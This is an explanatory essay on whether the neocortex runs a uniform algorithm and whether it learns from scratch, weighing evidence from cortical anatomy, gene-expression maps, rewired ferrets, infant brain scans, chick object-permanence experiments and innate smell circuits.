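The cortical column has done badly as a universal building block. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe problems that have persisted through seven decades of research. Neurons' responses shift abruptly about every half a millimetre, but stained tissue shows no boundaries between columns. Mountcastle later tried a much narrower unit, the minicolumn, but 90% of its synapses are with neurons more than 100 micrometres away. Many areas lack columns of the expected kind. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, response maps often occupy only some of the layers. Columns also vary between species and between individuals. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lack the columns that separate the two eyes' signals, and others have them in only part of the visual cortex but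 see normally.

The cortex could still run a common algorithm without being divided into neat compartments, but proponents of this idea need to propose a different unit that runs it.

### A circuit without boundaries

The leading candidate is the *canonical microcircuit* of Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin. It comes from work on the primary visual cortex of cats, in which researchers recorded from inside single neurons and stained them to trace their branches. The circuit diagram shows which types of neuron connect to which, but not where one copy of the circuit ends and the next begins.

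The neocortex's six layers are numbered from the surface down. A signal from the thalamus passes through them roughly like this:

- Layer 4 is the main point of entry. The signal arrives weak, and neurons amplify it by exciting one another while inhibitory neurons keep the activity in check.
- Layers 2 and 3, which the diagram treats as one, take the result from layer 4 and exchange signals with layer 5 in both directions.
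- Layer 5 sends signals down to layer 6 and out to regions beneath the cortex.
- Layer 6 sends many fairly weak connections back to the thalamus. O'Reilly thinks these carry the cortex's prediction of what will happen next, and that strong bursts from layer 5 then supply the actual outcome.
- Layer 1 has few neurons of its own. The upper branches of layer 5 neurons extend into it and pick up further signals from the thalamus.

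The diagram describes one area of one species, and its proponents assume the same wiring recurs elsewhere. Haueis and Margulies call it an open question whether the circuit is universal across mammals.

### What exactly is supposed to be uniform?

Even if every cortical area had the same circuit, the areas might do different things, just as two identical laptops can run different programs. If both laptops instead run the same training program, they share a learning rule, but the one trained on X-rays learns to detect fractures while the one trained on chess games learns to play chess.

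"The cortex is uniform" can mean that its areas share an anatomy, that they share a learning rule, or that they carry out the same computation in the adult. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone distinguished the last two in Marblestone and Karnofsky (2016), *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*. He thought a common learning rule was more plausible than a common computation, and a common communication interface was more plausible than either. With such an interface, specialised areas would send each other signals in a shared format but learn and compute in their own ways.

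Byrnes believes that areas of the cortex share one learning rule and one procedure for using what they have learned. He now writes, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, that a researcher who understood "Isocortex Area #147" really well would be well on the way to understanding any other part of the cortex (isocortex is the six-layered kind). He allows areas to differ in their wiring, settings and loss functions, which measure the errors that learning tries to reduce, so a visual area and a language area can end up doing very different jobs.

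### Counting neurons and reading genes

One test of uniform anatomy is to count the neurons under a given patch of cortical surface. Rockel and colleagues reported in 1980 that the number was nearly the same across areas and species, except for a much higher count in the primary visual cortex of primates. In 2008 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found large differences between primate species. Carlo and Stevens repeated the original counts with newer methods in 2013 and agreed with Rockel. Whoever is right, the counts are weak evidence about algorithms, because equal numbers of neurons can form different circuits, and engineers often build the same neural network in wide and narrow versions.

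Other anatomical differences are harder to dismiss. The best-known case against uniformity is *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), by the psychologist Gary Marcus, Marblestone and Tom Dean of Google. Its companion *Frequently Asked Questions* collects measurements from many laboratories. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, have on average up to 23 times as many dendritic spines as those in the primary visual areas. Spines are the tiny bumps where a neuron receives most of its excitatory input. About 75% of the inhibitory neurons in the primary visual cortex belong to a type that is much less common in the prefrontal cortex. In the motor cortex, which lacks a clear layer 4, the dominant local connections run down from layer 2 to layer 5, while in primary sensory areas prominent ones run upwards.

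Byrnes would call most of these differences settings, and that seems fair for some of them. Giving each unit 23 times as many inputs is a drastic change, but an engineer could make it without changing the algorithm. A difference in how synapses behave is harder to call a setting. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in the frontal cortex briefly strengthen, which may help keep activity going after a stimulus has ended. Changing that one property could make a circuit retain information instead of only responding to new input.

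In *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity* (2024), Chen, Fischer and colleagues measured the activity of 104 genes that distinguish types of neuron. They covered 10.3 million cells from nine mouse forebrain hemispheres, about 4.2 million of them in the cortex. No fine-grained type of excitatory neuron was confined to a single area. A typical type appeared in six to 12 of the 37 areas, but the proportions of types often changed abruptly near the border between two areas. A computer could identify which area a small block of cortex came from 75% of the time using gene activity and 69% of the time using the mix of cell types, compared with 8% when the researchers shuffled the data.

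Chen and colleagues also asked how much of an area's character comes from its input. They removed both eyes from four mice the day after birth and compared their brains at four weeks with those of four littermates. Losing the eyes changed the proportions of 16 cell types in the primary visual cortex but created no new types. It also made that area more like its neighbours. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its match with one neighbouring visual area rose from 0.76 to 0.85, and with another from 0.83 to 0.89. But its match with a normal primary visual cortex was still higher, at 0.98.

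These results fit a cortex that uses the same parts in different proportions and partly adjusts those proportions to its input, though even an accurate list of the parts doesn't show what they compute. Mountcastle thought that areas look different because of what they connect to, and the results from mice without eyes modestly support him. Most of the visual cortex's distinctive features survived in these mice, but a day-old mouse has already had some input from its eyes, even with the lids closed.

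### Rhythms in the layers

Recordings of electrical activity come a little closer to measuring the computation. In *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024) used probes with up to 32 contacts to record across the layers of 14 cortical areas in five macaques, from the primary visual cortex to the prefrontal cortex. Fast rhythms, at 50 to 150 cycles per second, were strongest in layers 2 and 3. Slower rhythms, at 10 to 30 cycles per second, were strongest in layers 5 and 6, and the strengths of the two crossed at about layer 4. Every area showed this pattern on average, and the team found a very similar one in marmosets and humans.

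The pattern was less clear in individual recordings. The team could identify it by eye in 61% of 810 recordings. An automatic method found it in 64%, and a version that let the frequency bands vary found it in 81%. Recordings from the same area also resembled each other more than they resembled recordings from other areas. The pattern fitted mouse cortex less well, which is a problem for a mechanism proposed for all mammals. Earlier studies had reported different layered patterns in two macaque areas, one that helps to recognise objects and one that helps to control eye movements.

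Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects a canonical mechanism for computation. It might, but shared anatomy alone could also produce it, even if different cortical areas compute different things.

Local networks differ between cortical regions at the level of single neurons. Matsuda, Shirakami and colleagues (2023), in *Whole-Brain Evaluation of Cortical Microconnectomes*, kept slices of mouse cortex alive and recorded from up to about 1,000 neurons at once, covering 16 groups of regions. Frontal slices had unusually dense active neurons and unusually strong connections with the deeper layers. A slice gets no signals from the rest of the brain, so the difference must lie in the local tissue. But the mice were three to five weeks old, so their circuits could have diverged through learning. The finer comparisons are also uncertain because each group had only two to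 four mice.

### The rewired ferrets

The most famous evidence for uniformity comes from experiments by Mriganka Sur's group, described in *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023). In day-old ferrets, the researchers diverted nerve fibres from the eye into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, so that the auditory cortex received visual signals. When the ferrets grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as patches of visual cortex do. The sideways connections within the auditory cortex also came to resemble those of the visual cortex, although nobody had operated on the cortex itself.

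In a follow-up study, the group trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the normal visual pathway had little effect on how well they detected light on the affected side. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely lost this ability but could still detect sounds. So the animals had been using their auditory cortex to see.

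Makin and Krakauer admire the experiments but reject the usual conclusion that the auditory cortex took on a new function. They argue that a new function requires a new input, a new computation and evidence that the animal uses that computation. The ferrets had the new input, and the map of line angles looks like a new computation. But the behavioural test only required the ferrets to detect a light, which they could do without knowing the angle of a line. An area that detects sounds might detect a light in the same way. Sur's group had suggested something similar, that primary sensory areas may "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

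Makin and Krakauer deny that a cortical area can learn a job for which it lacks the underlying capacity. This objection can be compatible with uniformity. If the auditory cortex could process vision because it was already doing something general, then two areas with different jobs share an operation, as Mountcastle claimed.

The ferret experiments don't show how much of the cortex shares one kind of algorithm. Marcus and colleagues point out that the surgeons relied on the growing fibres' own guidance system, including molecular signals that vision and hearing have in common. The rewired cortex kept some of its auditory features, and the ferrets' sight was imperfect. In 2014, Marcus and colleagues could find no experiment that had successfully sent visual signals into an area as different as the prefrontal cortex. In 2023, Makin and Krakauer still called the result of such an experiment an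 open question.

*How uniform is the neocortex?* ultimately favours uniformity but also describes a rival explanation. The cortex might have one ready-made response to visual input and another to sound, just as stem cells start out alike and become skin or muscle depending on their surroundings, because their genes contain a program for each. In that case, a ferret's auditory cortex could build a map of line angles without running a general learning algorithm. This explanation works less well for skills that humans did not evolve to have, such as judging a position in Go, unless those skills combine several older ones.

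The human cases have the same problem as the ferrets. Blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled their reading errors. But Makin and Krakauer report that most of the changes in blind people occur in higher visual areas, some of which may already respond to touch or sound in people who can see. The essay on uniformity cites a man who lost the left half of his brain at the age of five and later graduated from college and held a steady job. In most people the right half already does some language processing, so his may not have had to take on language from scratch. These cases are good evidence that similar areas can stand in for each other, but much weaker evidence that any area can stand in for any other.

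### Ten computations and one reply

Marcus and colleagues think that the cortex contains many different building blocks. They list ten computations that it seems to perform, with a possible mechanism and location for each. For example, they suggest that the visual system classifies images quickly by pooling the responses of simple feature detectors, and that the prefrontal cortex holds a telephone number in mind through self-sustaining activity. They also suggest that language and motor areas produce sequences through chains of neurons in which each sets off the next, and that circuits linking the prefrontal cortex with the basal ganglia perform *variable binding*, which means attaching a particular item to a general role, such as "dog" to the subject of a sentence.

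"The Atoms of Neural Computation" describes its list of ten computations as preliminary, and parts of the list support the view it argues against, that the whole cortex runs one kind of algorithm. The paper places two of the ten, routing information and controlling signal strength, in many cortical areas. A single algorithm might still carry out the other eight in different circumstances.

Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, tries to show this for each of the ten in turn. He supposes that the cortex builds a huge number of small models, each of which predicts that certain other models or inputs will be active. The cortex can combine a model for "purple" with one for "jar" to represent a purple jar. On this account, items stay in working memory because models fade gradually after use. Every area can learn sequences, including visual areas, since people learn to recognise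 a splash as easily as a still object. To understand "You jump", the cortex combines models for the two words with models for nouns, verbs and sentences in which a noun precedes a verb.

Byrnes's reply makes it less obvious that ten jobs need ten mechanisms, but it consists of verbal sketches, several of them very brief. He says, for example, that he hasn't really looked into working memory. His treatment of binding also skips the hard part, which is how the cortex keeps track of which animal did the chasing when "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" activate the same models for dog, cat and chase. For decision making, he keeps the cortex uniform by assigning much of the work to a special mechanism outside it, in the basal ganglia. He later added a warning that the post has "a number of mistakes and confusions", though he still holds its conclusion.

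### One way of learning, many things to learn

Two of the three critics have been more sympathetic to uniformity at other times. In an earlier conference paper, *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, Dean, Corrado and Shlens gave a qualified yes to the question of whether the cortex's regular structure implies a single algorithm. Marblestone moved in that direction after the critique. By April 2016 he thought that the list of ten addressed what the areas compute, when a better question might be how they learn.

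Later that year, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed that the brain has powerful, general ways of learning but trains different areas on different *cost functions*. A cost function, like Byrnes's loss function, measures how badly a circuit performs, and learning adjusts the circuit to reduce the cost. In their example, an area might first learn to find faces using a crude innate cue, two dots above a line. Signals from other parts of the brain could then train it to notice socially important expressions. The general learning mechanism needn't contain anything specific to faces.

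Marblestone still expected considerable variety. He and his co-authors thought the brain probably uses several kinds of learning, and that genes specify some circuits that need to learn very little. He told Karnofsky that the brain might have 20 or 30 fundamental processes, which he considered a small number because scientists could hope to understand them all. He also compared cortical areas to a hand and a foot, which develop from related genetic programs but differ in important ways. His view allows for more variety than Byrnes's, though the two agree that much of the variety among areas could come from what trains them.

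AI has made it more plausible that the whole cortex uses a common learning rule. The same general method can train networks to recognise images, produce speech and play Go, so very different skills don't require different learning rules. But these results show only that a cortex could use a single rule.

Direct evidence has to come from observing how synapses change. O'Reilly thinks that cortical synapses learn by comparing a prediction with the outcome that follows about a tenth of a second later. He cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026), who made pairs of connected neurons fire at one rate for 100 milliseconds and then at the same or a different rate for another 100. After ten repetitions, a rise from 25 to 50 impulses per second had strengthened the connection, and a fall from 50 to 25 had weakened it. A steady rate of 25 or 50 left it unchanged. On the traditional view that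 neurons strengthen their connections by being active together, the steady 50 should have produced the most strengthening.

The experiment compared patterns of firing, not areas of the cortex, so it supports a candidate for the common rule but does not show that every area uses it. O'Reilly also describes a faster kind of learning, in which one strong event can affect synapses that were active several seconds earlier. Researchers first studied it in the hippocampus and have recently found something similar in layer 5 of the neocortex. The cortex may therefore have at least two learning rules. It could still be uniform if every area used the same rules, and a researcher who understood one area would then understand much about the others.

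### From three layers to six

Byrnes has another argument, which doesn't depend on knowing the learning rule. Some parts of the cortex, including the hippocampus, have only about three layers. Zones with an intermediate structure lie between these and the six-layered areas, so one kind of cortex changes into the other fairly smoothly. Byrnes argues that two unrelated algorithms couldn't blend like this. No series of small changes turns a program for sorting lists into one for solving logic puzzles and leaves a useful program at every step. But an engineer can gradually shrink some of the layers in a neural network until they vanish, and the network can still learn at every stage.

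Smooth change across the cortex doesn't guarantee a single algorithm. Suppose one program forecasts that tomorrow will be as warm as today, and another forecasts the average temperature for the date. Today is 20 degrees and the average is 14. A half-and-half mixture forecasts 17, and a mixture that leans slightly towards today's weather forecasts 18. Every mixture gives a sensible forecast, even though the two programs work differently. Cortical tissue could also be a mixture, with the proportions of two circuits changing gradually from one end to the other.

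Byrnes also draws a conclusion about algorithms from a gradation in anatomy. If evolution copied an old area and then modified the copy, as Marblestone's comparison with hands and feet suggests, the two might still look related long after they had begun to work differently. Change across the cortex isn't always gradual, either. In the mice that Chen and colleagues studied, the mix of cell types often shifted sharply at the borders between six-layered areas. Byrnes's argument is evidence against the idea that the three-layered and six-layered cortex have nothing in common, but it can't establish whether they run a single algorithm with different settings or a family of related algorithms.

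### Results that would count against uniformity

The claim that cortical anatomy is uniform is already false if it means that all areas are built alike. Testing the looser claim, that every area contains a version of the canonical microcircuit, requires wiring maps detailed enough to trace individual connections in several distant areas. Marblestone said in 2016 that no such set of maps existed. If maps of the visual, motor and prefrontal cortex showed that the main routes between layers differed in kind, not just in strength, the canonical microcircuit would describe only sensory cortex.

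To test for a common learning rule, researchers could repeat Jang and colleagues' experiment on the same type of neuron in each of those three areas. A difference in speed would count as a different setting of the same rule. If a rise in firing strengthened connections in the visual cortex but weakened them in the prefrontal cortex, and changing the timing didn't remove the difference, the two areas would have different rules.

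If the prefrontal cortex of a young ferret received plenty of visual fibres but never organised itself to process their signals, that would seriously challenge the claim that the adult cortex computes uniformly. The experimenters would have to show that the fibres had formed working synapses, since otherwise the failure might only mean that the surgery hadn't worked. Byrnes's version of the hypothesis suggests a broader test, in which researchers build a model that accurately predicts the activity of one cortical area, then try to make it fit others by changing only its inputs, settings, wiring and loss functions. If each new area required a new mechanism, understanding one area would be of little help in understanding the rest.

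## Does the cortex begin life without useful content?

According to Byrnes's learning-from-scratch hypothesis, the cortex starts life with no useful knowledge in its connections. This doesn't follow from the cortex using the same learning rule everywhere, because a cortex with a uniform rule could still start with such knowledge. A falsifiable version of the hypothesis is that no part of the cortex, striatum or cerebellum ever gives the animal useful output that it has not learned to give.

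Because brains keep growing after birth, an ability that appeared at six months only because a circuit had finished growing would count against the hypothesis as much as one present on the first day. Byrnes expects a few small exceptions, so one counterexample wouldn't make him give up the broad picture. But it would show that this kind of tissue can hold inborn content, and raise the reasonable question of how much more there is.

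Neuroscientists seldom put the question this way, and Byrnes isn't sure how many would agree with him. O'Reilly thinks the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the mind with many specialised modules, would probably disagree. Byrnes is confident mostly because he has assumed the hypothesis for years and could still explain one fact about the brain after another. That is some evidence, since a badly wrong assumption should have left him stuck. But an inventive theorist can explain most things, so direct evidence should count for more.

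### What newborns can do without a cortex

If Byrnes is right, everything useful a newborn does without having learned it must come from other parts of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. Some specialists think it does. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes cites John Morton and Mark Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that mechanisms below the cortex mainly control how newborns perceive and move. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph went further in 2023, arguing that at birth the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs, and that it gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. They also think researchers on early childhood often credit the cortex with things the brainstem does.

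Animals can manage surprisingly well without a cortex. In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024), Byrnes mentions rats whose entire cortex had been surgically removed. They could still swim to a visible platform and climb onto it, but as he recalls, they failed when the platform was just under the surface and they had to work out its position from distant landmarks.

These findings fit the hypothesis that a newborn's cortex is empty. They also fit its main rival, which is that the cortex is full of inborn knowledge but can't yet send useful commands to the muscles.

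Experiments on newborns are also easy to misread. For decades researchers have argued over whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may just do it whenever something interests them. Byrnes was alarmed to find two respected books treating the imitation as an established fact. Older babies have had plenty of time to learn, and he estimates that a three-month-old has had 4 million waking seconds of experience.

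### Fifty billion cells and a small genome

Byrnes's argument from uniformity can be no stronger than the evidence for uniformity, which is mixed. He also makes a more unusual argument based on *pattern separation*, which he and others think is the job of tiny neurons called granule cells. These cells combine a limited number of signals in a huge number of ways. A growling dog and a friendly one set off many of the same signals, such as fur, four legs and barking, so it is hard for a circuit to learn to treat them differently. But if one granule cell happens to combine "barking" with "wagging tail", it will respond only to the friendly dog, and the next circuit can learn from that cell.

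Byrnes thinks that within each small neighbourhood, granule cells get their inputs at random. If so, a particular cell will stand for something different in every animal, so evolution can't prepare the next circuit to make good use of it, and that circuit has to learn. He says there are granule cells in the cerebellum, the hippocampus and layer 4 of many cortical areas. He also points out that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar structure.

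The size of the genome gives him another reason to believe in chance. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells. Suppose each one takes 4 inputs and has 100 fibres within reach. The 100 is an assumption. The number of ways to choose 4 fibres from 100 is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225.

Specifying one of about 3.9 million possibilities takes roughly 22 bits. For 50 billion cells that comes to 1.1 trillion bits, or about 137 gigabytes. The human genome holds less than 1 gigabyte and also has to encode the rest of the body. The assumed number of fibres within reach makes little difference, since with only 50 the total would still be about 111 gigabytes.

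So the genes can't list these connections one by one, but they could contain a rule for making them. "Connect to the four nearest fibres" is a very short instruction that would settle all 50 billion choices, just as a computer program a few lines long can print a billion digits of pi. The calculation rules out a wiring diagram with no pattern, but not one that a compact rule could generate, and some of those diagrams might be useful from the start.

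The neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same limit. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), he argued that the brain's wiring has to pass through a "genomic bottleneck", which forces the genes to encode compact rules, and that these rules, rather than clever learning, account for most of what animals do. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single thing, when the bottleneck could produce a brainstem full of useful inborn circuits and a cortex with none. The objection is fair, but it also means that the size of the genome can't settle the question for either of them. Settling it requires examining the cortex to see whether its early wiring is useful.

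### Order before sight

Jan, the commenter who asked when a brain counts as "initialised", was willing to accept random wiring in the cerebellum but doubted it in the cortex. Sensory areas of the cortex contain maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the world, and these maps look similar in species that have evolved separately for tens of millions of years. If all 100 fibres near a cell carry signals from about the same spot on the retina, the cell will respond to that spot whichever four it connects to, and the next layer could be genetically wired to suit. Jan added that connections from layer 4 to the layers above don't look random, because they attach to particular parts of the receiving neuron and neighbouring connections tend to be active together.

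Jan's strongest evidence came from animals that had never seen anything because experimenters had kept their eyelids shut. Neurons in their visual cortex still responded to lines at particular angles. Young animals whose eyelids are left alone can already get around fairly well when they first open their eyes.

Byrnes asked whether this would be true without retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that sweep across the retina, without light, before the eyes open. He suggests that they act as practice data. The front of a wave may resemble a moving edge in the input the cortex receives. A neuron that strengthened its connections to inputs that were active together could therefore become tuned to edges at one angle before the animal had seen a real one.

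Jan replied that blocking retinal waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. In mutant mice with less orderly retinal waves, neurons in the visual system respond to the wrong parts of the scene, and the mice fail to follow moving stripes. The mutant mice are more informative because their retinas are active but the activity is badly organised. If the cortex merely needed some stimulation to grow properly, their vision should have developed normally. Although Jan supplied this evidence, it favours Byrnes's position.

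But genes build the retina that makes the waves. According to Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, nativists count knowledge as innate if it develops from a person's initial state without needing input from the environment. An edge detector trained by retinal waves is innate by that standard and also learned by Byrnes's definition. So the visual cortex could get a head start from evolution, as Jan believes, and get it by learning, as Byrnes believes.

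### Can the hypothesis still fail?

If learning in the womb counts, defenders of the hypothesis can respond to almost any discovery about what newborns know by saying the cortex learned it before birth. Jan illustrated the problem with an extreme case, a brain that starts with random connections and has an innate learning rule whose first step is to set every connection to its adult value. This brain would technically learn from scratch, but everything it knew would be inborn. Real brains do nothing this extreme, though learning does create and remove connections as well as adjust their strength.

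One test of the hypothesis is whether different signals would have produced different content. Jan's imaginary brain fails this test because it ends up with the same connections whatever happens to it. The visual cortex seems to pass, at least partly, because disorderly waves lead to a disorderly cortex. A stronger experiment would replace the normal waves with equally orderly ones in an unusual pattern, such as nearly always sweeping in the same direction. If the neurons became tuned to that pattern, the cortex would be learning from the waves, but if they developed their normal tuning anyway, the waves would only be helping to carry out an innate plan.

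Jan also asked why evolution would leave useful knowledge out of the cortex, when there have been edges to see for as long as there have been eyes. He first called learning from scratch computationally intractable, but Byrnes answered that he had trained an image-recognition network from random connections on his laptop. Jan then made the weaker claim that an animal has too much to learn and too little time to learn it all without help. He pointed out that even Byrnes's network had a built-in preference for local patterns, which engineers introduced because networks without it learned badly. Byrnes's hypothesis allows for that kind of help, and retinal waves could supply more.

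### Ducks, trees and faces at two months

Brain scans of babies have recently become much better. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 awake two-month-olds for *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*. Each baby lay on a beanbag in sound-cancelling headphones and looked at bright pictures for 15 to 20 minutes (Trinity College Dublin, *I see a rubber duck*, 2026). The pictures came from 12 categories, including cats, birds, rubber ducks, shopping carts and trees. The team could predict which category a baby was looking at from the activity in the baby's visual cortex.

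The babies' patterns resembled those of adults, and differed between living and non-living things and between large and small ones. Nature Asia (2026) comments that the results raise the question of how much of this organisation is present from birth. The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* reports that 65 of the babies came back at nine months, and that their patterns then resembled those of adults more closely.

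Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found that parts of the cortex responded selectively to faces in infants aged 2.6 to 9.6 months. Their paper, *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, combined scans of 65 infants who had watched films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes.

These studies refute the idea that a baby's cortex produces nothing but noise for months, but they are much weaker evidence against Byrnes's hypothesis. At the rate he assumes, a two-month-old has had more than 2 million waking seconds in which to learn, and faces are among the things it sees most often. The scans also measure what information is in the cortex, whereas the hypothesis is about what the cortex does for the animal. Ducks and trees could produce different patterns in the cortex even if the rest of the baby's brain made no use of the difference. Scans in the first days of life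 would leave less time for learning from sight, but they still wouldn't show whether the rest of the brain uses the information.

In *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth*, Labonte, Moser and colleagues (2025) scanned eight sleeping newborns within a few weeks of birth to see whether the cortex was already divided into areas. They looked for borders where the pattern of connections with the rest of the brain changed abruptly. In the six babies with enough data, they found areas that were reliable from one day's scans to another's. The layout differed from baby to baby, and it was no less settled in the areas for complex thought than in those for sensation and movement.

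In animals, a rough map of the future areas forms in the embryo, and sensory input then sharpens the borders. The mice that lost their eyes the day after birth fit this account, since their visual cortex kept most of its distinctive cell types. This is good evidence that genes lay out the cortex, but Byrnes already accepts innate large-scale wiring, and an area can have firm borders before it contains anything useful.

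### Core knowledge and the chicks who wouldn't learn

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks babies begin with much more than a layout. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, describes six systems of "core knowledge" that deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. These systems emerge early in infancy and work automatically, somewhere between perception and belief. Spelke argues that children learn so fast because they build on these systems. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, admire her evidence but ask how the knowledge arises.

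Chicks are easier to study than babies because an experimenter can control everything a chick has ever seen. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in rooms where video screens showed a single virtual object. A chick treats the object as its mother and tries to stay near it. For four days, eight chicks never saw anything pass behind anything else. Then two virtual screens appeared and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near that screen than near the other, at least for the first 30 seconds or so.

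Another eight chicks watched the object disappear behind a screen thousands of times during their first four days. When the screen came down, four of the chicks always saw the object still there, while the other four always saw that it was behind the other screen instead. When the researchers tested them, all eight waited near the screen where the object had vanished. The two groups behaved alike, so seeing the impossible events had no apparent effect on where the chicks expected the object to be.

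Wood and colleagues conclude that the chicks' understanding of hidden objects develops before hatching. Byrnes finds the results convincing and considers several explanations. The chicks' learning algorithm might have a strong built-in bias toward objects that stay put, or the chicks might have learned from retinal waves inside the egg. He suspects, however, that no learning was involved. The brainstem may map the locations of things worth approaching and keep a location marked when the thing there goes out of sight.

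The thousands of failures weaken the retinal-wave explanation, because a chick that had learned about hidden objects from data should have begun to revise what it had learned, unless that learning had become fixed before it hatched. Byrnes admits he doesn't know whether a few thousand examples in four days is a lot. His brainstem explanation doesn't have this problem, and researchers could test it by silencing the chick's equivalent of the cortex and repeating the experiment. If the chicks still waited in the right place, their knowledge of objects would be inborn and would not depend on that region.

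Spelke's evidence that her other systems of knowledge appear early also doesn't show which part of the brain holds them. One of these systems is knowledge of social beings, which matters most to the safety arguments.

### The smell of a fox

Smell is a much harder case for Byrnes. A baby mouse will run from the scent of a fox even if it has never met a fox. On his account, the smell must reach the hypothalamus or brainstem by a route that avoids every part of the brain that learns from scratch. He can name such a route for the other senses. Signals from the eyes reach the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem, and taste signals reach their own area of the brainstem. But the best-studied route for innate responses to smell goes through the cortical amygdala, a layered strip of tissue that he counts as cortex.

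In a 2014 study reviewed in *The smell of fear* (2015), Cory Root and colleagues exposed mice to TMT, a chemical in the scent of a predator. The mice froze less and avoided TMT less when the researchers used light to block signals to the cortical amygdala from the olfactory bulb, the first brain region to receive signals from the nose. When the researchers switched on neurons at the front of the cortical amygdala, the mice froze and fled even though there was nothing to flee from.

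Root's laboratory has now traced the next steps. Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, found that stimulating the front of the region made mice avoid a place and stimulating the back attracted them to it. Neurons at the front connect mostly to the medial amygdala, and those at the back mostly to the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum. The team then silenced each set with a drug:

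| Neurons silenced | Attraction to 2-phenylethanol, a smell mice like | Aversion to TMT |
|---|---|---|
| Those connecting to the nucleus accumbens | Abolished | Unchanged |
| Those connecting to the medial amygdala | Unchanged | Reduced |

This appears to refute the strict form of the hypothesis, because the attraction is innate and useful, and it depends on part of the cortex that connects to part of the striatum.

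Byrnes recognised this problem early, in *I’m confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023). He gave a 60% chance that a closer look would make him move the medial amygdala into the Steering Subsystem, a 50% chance that the olfactory bulb connects directly to the hypothalamus or brainstem, as one study of rats had reported, and a 20% chance to something else. More than one of these could be true. He later found another report of a direct connection, and a little-studied part of the bulb that responds to predator odours and seems to bypass the cortex.

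A route that bypasses the cortical amygdala may well exist, because silencing neurons there weakened the aversion to TMT without abolishing it. But such a route can't explain why the attraction to 2-phenylethanol vanished. Classifying the medial amygdala as part of the steering side doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the signal has to pass through the cortical amygdala first.

The evidence fits another of Byrnes's ideas better, that some striatum-like regions begin as simple relays, which pass each signal on unchanged until learning modifies them. Something similar could be true of the cortical amygdala. Fibres from the olfactory bulb reach it in much the same pattern in every mouse, whereas they spread out widely in the neighbouring piriform cortex, which handles learned smells. Howe and colleagues recorded from 345 neurons in the cortical amygdala of 13 mice and could tell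 from the activity which of six odours was present, but not whether it was good or bad. The front and back of the region responded about equally to good and bad odours. So the brain may judge a smell to be bad further along, although nobody yet knows how signals for particular smells reach the right destination.

Still, a relay that sends fox odour to the right place before any learning is producing useful output. Byrnes could keep the basic idea of his division of labour by treating the cortical amygdala as part of the wiring that feeds the Steering Subsystem, but he would have to stop claiming that all of the cortex learns from scratch. In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025), he says he is still "mildly confused" about innate smell but felt able to stop pursuing the question.

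The region also learns. In *Experience-dependent critical period for synaptic plasticity in the rat olfactory amygdala* (2026), Aburto-Ponce, Fernández-Aburto and colleagues stimulated slices of rat brain to see how easily the incoming connections strengthened. In rats aged 16 to 25 days, the connections strengthened by up to about 30%. By the end of the first month, they no longer did, unless the researchers had blocked one of the rat's nostrils soon after birth. That looks like the "evolutionary pretraining" that Byrnes rejects for the cortex as a whole.

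Howe and colleagues' finding is a clear exception, but in a small and unusual part of the cortex. In a mouse, the part they studied has a volume of about one cubic millimetre and contains some 170,000 cells. It is unusual because smell, unlike the other senses, reaches the cortex without first passing through the thalamus. *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* (2021) calls for more research on what the region does in people. The finding makes inborn content elsewhere in the cortex somewhat more believable, but it is poor evidence that the areas for vision or language have any.

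### Experiments that would settle more of it

Nobody has ruled out that spontaneous activity in the nose or olfactory bulb trains the cortical amygdala before birth, as retinal waves seem to train the visual cortex. To test this, researchers could disrupt that activity in young mice, let it recover, and then present TMT for the first time. If the mice avoided TMT as usual, and silencing the cortical amygdala still weakened the response, the useful wiring would have formed without learning. If they didn't avoid it, the disruption might have either prevented learning or impaired the region's growth. To tell which, researchers would have to change the pattern of activity instead of disrupting it.

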